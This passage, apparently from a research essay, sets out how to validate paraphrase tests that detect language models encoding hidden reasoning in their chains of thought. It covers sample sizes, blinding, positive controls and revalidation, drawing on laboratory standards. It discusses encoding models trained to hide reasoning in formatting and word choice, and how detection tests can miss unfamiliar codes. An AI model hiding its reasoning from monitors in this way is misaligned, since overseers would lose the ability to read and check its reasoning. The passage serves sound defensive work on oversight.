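Suppose testers train two encoding models with different codes and collect 1,000 transcripts from each. The test finds the first code every time and the second one never. It has flagged 1,000 of 2,000 transcripts, so the usual formula gives a detection rate of 50%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. That margin is far too narrow, because the transcripts from each model share a code and a training run. The testers have sampled only two codes, and the test found one of them. The 95% confidence interval for one success in two attempts runs from 1% to 99%.

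Verdicts on transcripts from the same model rarely agree so completely. If there are $k$ models with $m$ transcripts each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on two transcripts from the same model, the effective number of independent transcripts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If a study has ten models with 100 transcripts each, and transcripts from the same model have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 transcripts provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many transcripts from the same models would raise this effective sample size only to about 50, so increasing it much further requires training more models.

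A paraphrase test usually gives one verdict per model, based on the average loss of accuracy, so it is natural to count models. However, testing three copies that learned the same code from different random starting points shows only how much training varies, not how the test would handle another code. A general claim about codes in formatting and word choice requires a different code for each control.

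### How many models the study needs

A negative result brings a 10% probability of encoding below 1% only if the test's detection rate is at least 91.4%. To show this rate with 95% confidence, the test has to flag 34 out of 34 independent encoding models, or 53 out of 54 if one miss is allowed. To show with the same confidence that it flags at most 5% of blanks, it has to pass 59 out of 59 blanks, or 92 out of 93 if one false alarm is allowed.

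A test that only just met these standards would almost certainly fail the study. With a true detection rate of 95%, it would have a 17% chance of flagging all 34 models, and with a rate of 98%, about a 50% chance. Testers therefore have to pick a target dose well above the detection limit. In the earlier hypothetical paraphrase test, the cut-off was a loss of 3.5 points and the detection limit was 6.4 points. For a 90% chance of passing each half of the study, the cut-off would have to be about 5.4 points, and the encoding models would have to lose about 10.3. Under the same assumptions, that loss corresponds to 19% of reasoning steps in code instead of 11%. The calculation relies on the far tails of a normal distribution, which real results often don't fit, so the true figure could well be higher.

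Published studies are far smaller than this. Liu and colleagues ran a paraphrase test on three encoding models, which had different codebooks but shared a base model and a style of substitution. Even for a test that flagged all three, the lower bound on the detection rate would be only 37%.

For the loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues again used one base model, training three copies of it for each of six codes. The codes carry hidden messages, not reasoning. With the assumed cut-off of 10 points, heavy rewording detected four of the six codes, which gives a lower bound of 27% on the detection rate. If all three copies of each code gave the same verdict, counting copies instead of codes would give 12 out of 18 and raise the bound to 45%, although no more codes had been tested.

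Schulz and colleagues have the most varied set, with eight trained models from four developers, but the models use only three codes among them. They tested the text only with a judge.

A smaller study can still be worth doing. This table assumes that the test flags every encoding model and has a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Encoding models, all flagged | Lower 95% bound on detection rate | Probability of encoding after a negative result, starting at 10% |
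|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 55% | 5.0% |
| 14 | 81% | 2.2% |
| 34 | 92% | 1.0% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.6% |

Fourteen models provide most of the benefit of 34, and there are other ways to save money:

- Testers who need a perfect score can stop at the first miss. A test with a true detection rate of 80% will miss one of the first five models on average, so a poor test fails cheaply. The testers give up a good estimate of the detection rate.
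- They can train every code into one small base model, using a light method of fine-tuning as Liu and colleagues did. They then learn little about how results vary between base models.
- They can prompt a model to encode instead of training it. This rarely works, since Karpov found that encoding did no better than meaningless filler in current frontier models. GPT-5.5 managed it on the packing puzzle, but that is one code on one task.
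- A program can encipher as many finished transcripts as they like, but these suit only a judge or a comparison of two readers.
- Several organisations can share the work. ICH accepts data from multiple sites if all of them meet the same criteria, which it calls co-validation. Seven developers could train five models each. They would have to agree on a protocol and trust each other's checks, but their codes would probably be more independent than 35 codes from one team.

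Whichever design they choose, testers shouldn't validate the test on models they used to set the cut-off or improve the rewording prompt. For procedures that rely on a fitted statistical model, ICH likewise requires an independent set of samples for the final validation.

### Hiding the labels

A paraphrase test is mostly automatic, but people still decide whether a rewording is too garbled to use and whether to repeat a run that stopped halfway. Someone who knows which models encode their reasoning may decide differently for those models.

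The group that trains the models should give them random labels and withhold the key from the group that runs the test. Before the test, the training group has to discard any models that don't use their codes, since if it waited, it could discard the models the test missed. An analyst then turns the losses into verdicts before anyone reveals the key. Neither the testers nor the analyst should know how many models encode, because a tester who has flagged 30 models and knows there are 34 has a reason to look harder at the borderline cases.

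Even when the labels are hidden, participants can still know they are being tested, and this can affect their results. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, measured this effect by sending blood samples with known lead levels to up to 42 laboratories, once openly as a test and once disguised as patient samples. Of the open results, 4.5% were unacceptable, compared with 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, seven of 22 laboratories passed on the open samples and failed on the disguised ones. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences too small to matter to patients, but testing only with open samples would have understated the error rate by about three quarters.

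Testers of language models may also take more care during a validation study, for instance by checking rewordings by hand. Their employer could check for this by occasionally slipping an encoding model into their routine work. The Houston Forensic Science Center plants invented cases in six of its sections, from toxicology to fingerprints. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that the center first studied how real evidence reaches each section, so that the invented cases would look like ordinary ones. This is necessary because, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes, open tests differ from casework in their packaging and paperwork. A language model's size and writing style could similarly reveal that it is a test. A model with 7 billion parameters would stand out immediately among a developer's latest checkpoints,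 so the planted model needs to be a copy of the developer's own model that encodes its reasoning.

### Controls in every run

A validation study shows that the test worked during the study. Testers also need to know that it worked on the day they tested the production model, so they should test an encoding model and a blank alongside it.

CDC (2023), the US public health agency, has strict rules for the controls in its COVID-19 test. The test uses PCR, which copies genetic material until there is enough to detect. Laboratories run synthetic viral material, which must come out positive, and plain water, which must come out negative. They also process human cells without the virus, to show that they can extract genetic material without contaminating it. If any of these controls gives the wrong result, the laboratory has to declare the run invalid and repeat the test.

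Each patient's sample also contains its own control, a human gene that should be present in any proper swab. If the test finds neither the virus nor the human gene, the laboratory must report the sample as invalid rather than negative, because the swab may have picked up too few cells or the extraction may have failed.

*COVID-19 PCR* (Pasqualotto and Seus, 2023) shows how this rule can prevent false negatives. Among 10,311 samples at a Brazilian hospital, the signal from the human gene was late or missing in 252. The laboratory extracted genetic material again from 103 of these, and 30 tested positive. If it had reported all 103 as negative, about three in ten of those reports would have been wrong. Of the 252 samples with a faulty control, 23% were positive, compared with 35% of all samples the hospital processed in those two months.

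In a paraphrase test, the closest equivalent to the human gene is the benefit that the tested model gets from its chain of thought. If its accuracy stays the same when testers remove the chain, then destroying a code in the chain couldn't lower it either, and the tasks were too easy to reveal anything. The rules could look like this:

| Encoding model and blank in the same run | Tested model without its chain | Tested model with a reworded chain | Report |
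|---|---|---|---|
| Either gives the wrong result | any | any | Run void, repeat |
| Both correct | large loss | below the cut-off | No encoding detected |
| Both correct | large loss | above the cut-off | Possible encoding, investigate |
| Both correct | little or no loss | below the cut-off | Invalid, use harder tasks |
| Both correct | little or no loss | above the cut-off | Invalid, check the rewording |

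The last row departs from CDC's rules, which accept a positive result for the virus even when the human gene isn't detected, because a sample with too few cells can't produce a false viral signal. Rewording a chain of thought, however, can produce a false sign of encoded reasoning. If rewording hurts performance more than removing the chain does, the likely cause is that the reworded text is confusing rather than that a code was lost.

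Testers could also check the rewording itself. *PCR inhibition in qPCR, dPCR and MPS* describes internal controls as one of the two main ways to notice that something in a sample is blocking the reaction. Similarly, testers could plant a harmless random pattern, such as a choice between two synonyms, in some of the tested model's transcripts and see whether a program can still read the pattern after rewording. If the program can, the rewording was too light for that model's text. This check covers only the kind of pattern the testers planted.

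Routine use requires more than one encoding model. CLSI asks laboratories checking a detection limit to run control materials at two levels every day. A strong code would reveal a gross failure, such as a rewording model that returns the text unchanged, and a code near the detection limit would reveal a gradual loss of sensitivity. A sound test misses 5% of controls at its detection limit, so the weak control will void some good runs.

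Testers may be tempted to repeat a run until the controls pass. If the true detection rate had fallen to 50%, three attempts would produce at least one pass 88% of the time. The protocol should therefore allow one repeat before testers have to find the cause of the failure, and they should report every void run.

Passing these checks is necessary but doesn't prove much. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to instrument calibration checks, because failing one invalidates any claim of accuracy but passing one doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field. The CDC warns that its test may miss a virus that has mutated in the stretch of genetic material the test looks for, though the synthetic control would still come out positive. Similarly, a test for encoded reasoning would still detect a familiar code in the encoding model used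 as a control, even if it missed an unfamiliar code in the production model.

### When to repeat the study

After a procedure changes, ICH may require a company to repeat part or all of the validation, depending on which aspects of performance the change could affect.

A new rewording model or prompt could affect all of them. When Anwar and colleagues changed only the prompt, the number of loan codes above the assumed cut-off rose from two to four. The heavier prompt also damaged information that mattered to the decision in 12–24% of the summaries, depending on the code. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, replaced GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 2.0 Flash and got similar scores. Testers can't know in advance whether a change will matter, but they can find out with fairly little work by rerunning the encoding models and blanks they already have. They should do so whenever a provider updates a rewording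 model, just as CDC tells laboratories to run the positive controls on each new batch of kits before testing any patients' samples.

A new version of the tested model takes more work to validate, since it needs its own blanks and newly trained encoding copies. Testers could start by training five of the old codes into the new version and comparing the recoveries with the earlier ones, using a limit they set beforehand. Five successes show only that the detection rate is at least 55%, so this shortcut relies on the older results still applying. If the recoveries differ by more than the limit, the testers need a full study.

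New tasks change the matrix, so the existing encoding models may be enough only if they also use their codes on those tasks. A model that learned to encode its reasoning about arithmetic may write plainly when it programs. When a different organisation takes over the test, ICH suggests repeating part of the validation or having both organisations analyse the same representative samples. For example, an outside evaluator and a developer could each run the test on the same ten models and compare verdicts.

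### Small open models and frontier models

An encoding model built on a small open model can show that a test is bad, but it can't show that the test works on a frontier model. If rewording leaves a formatting code intact in a small model's simple arithmetic, it will probably leave the same code intact in a frontier model's denser text. A successful result on the small model is less likely to carry over, because the rewording model may struggle with the larger model's text. The larger model may also do reasoning internally that the smaller one has to write down, so it loses less accuracy when rewording removes the code.

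Larger models may also use codes that smaller ones can't learn, as some of Schulz and colleagues' results on the packing puzzle suggest. If so, controls built only from small models would leave out the codes that matter most.

Outside researchers can test how far their results carry over to larger models by training the same codes into models of several sizes. If recovery stays level as the models grow, it is more reasonable to assume a similar level for a frontier model, though that is still a guess. If recovery falls as the models grow, the researchers shouldn't extrapolate their results to a frontier model.

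A developer can do much better because it has its own base model and training pipeline. Anthropic, for example, could add a positive control to its paraphrase-and-retrain test like this:

1. Copy a checkpoint of the production model and train it to use a code on the same kind of problems.
2. Check that its answers depend on the code, and measure the dose.
3. Put its chains through the same rewording and retraining as the production model's.
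4. Do the same with a matched copy that had equal training without a code, and compare the losses.

This would test every assumption behind the published negative results, from the rewording to the final benchmark. If the developer can't get its model to reason in a code, a program could insert one into the reasoning chains the developer has already collected. That would show whether rewording removes the code and whether the base model learns to write it, but not whether removing the code lowers accuracy.

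Training 34 such copies of a frontier model would be expensive. A sensible compromise is to use many small encoding models to weed out bad tests, and perhaps five large ones to check the tests that remain. The developer should restrict access to the large models because it has trained them to hide their reasoning. It should also keep their transcripts out of the training data for later models, which might otherwise learn the codes and become useless as blanks.

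### A reporting template

ICH asks for a report that summarises the validation results. For a paraphrase test, this report could fit on one page. Every number in this example is an assumption.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Decide whether version 4 of the production model encodes its reasoning on programming tasks |
| Test | Paraphrase test; rewording model, prompt and host fixed on 1 March; one rewording per transcript |
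| Codes covered | Formatting and word choice |
| Codes not covered | Choice and order of reasoning steps |
| Target dose | 20% of reasoning steps in code |
| Pass marks | All 34 encoding models flagged, no false alarms in 59 blanks; cut-off 5.4 points |
| Encoding models | 41 trained, each with its own code; 7 discarded before testing because they ignored their codes; 5 of the remaining 34 built on the production model's base |
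| Blanks | 59 models with matched training, from 12 base models |
| Blinding | A separate team held the labels until the analyst had submitted all verdicts |
| Detection rate | 34 of 34; lower 95% bound 92% |
| False alarms | 0 of 59; upper 95% bound 5% |
| Void runs | 1 of 6 on the production model; the test missed the weak control, and the repeat was valid |
| Production model | Lost 0.6 points after rewording and 38 points without its chain of thought |
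| Conclusion | No encoding detected of the kinds covered, at or above the target dose, on programming tasks |
| Repeat the validation if | The rewording model, its prompt, the production model or the type of task changes |
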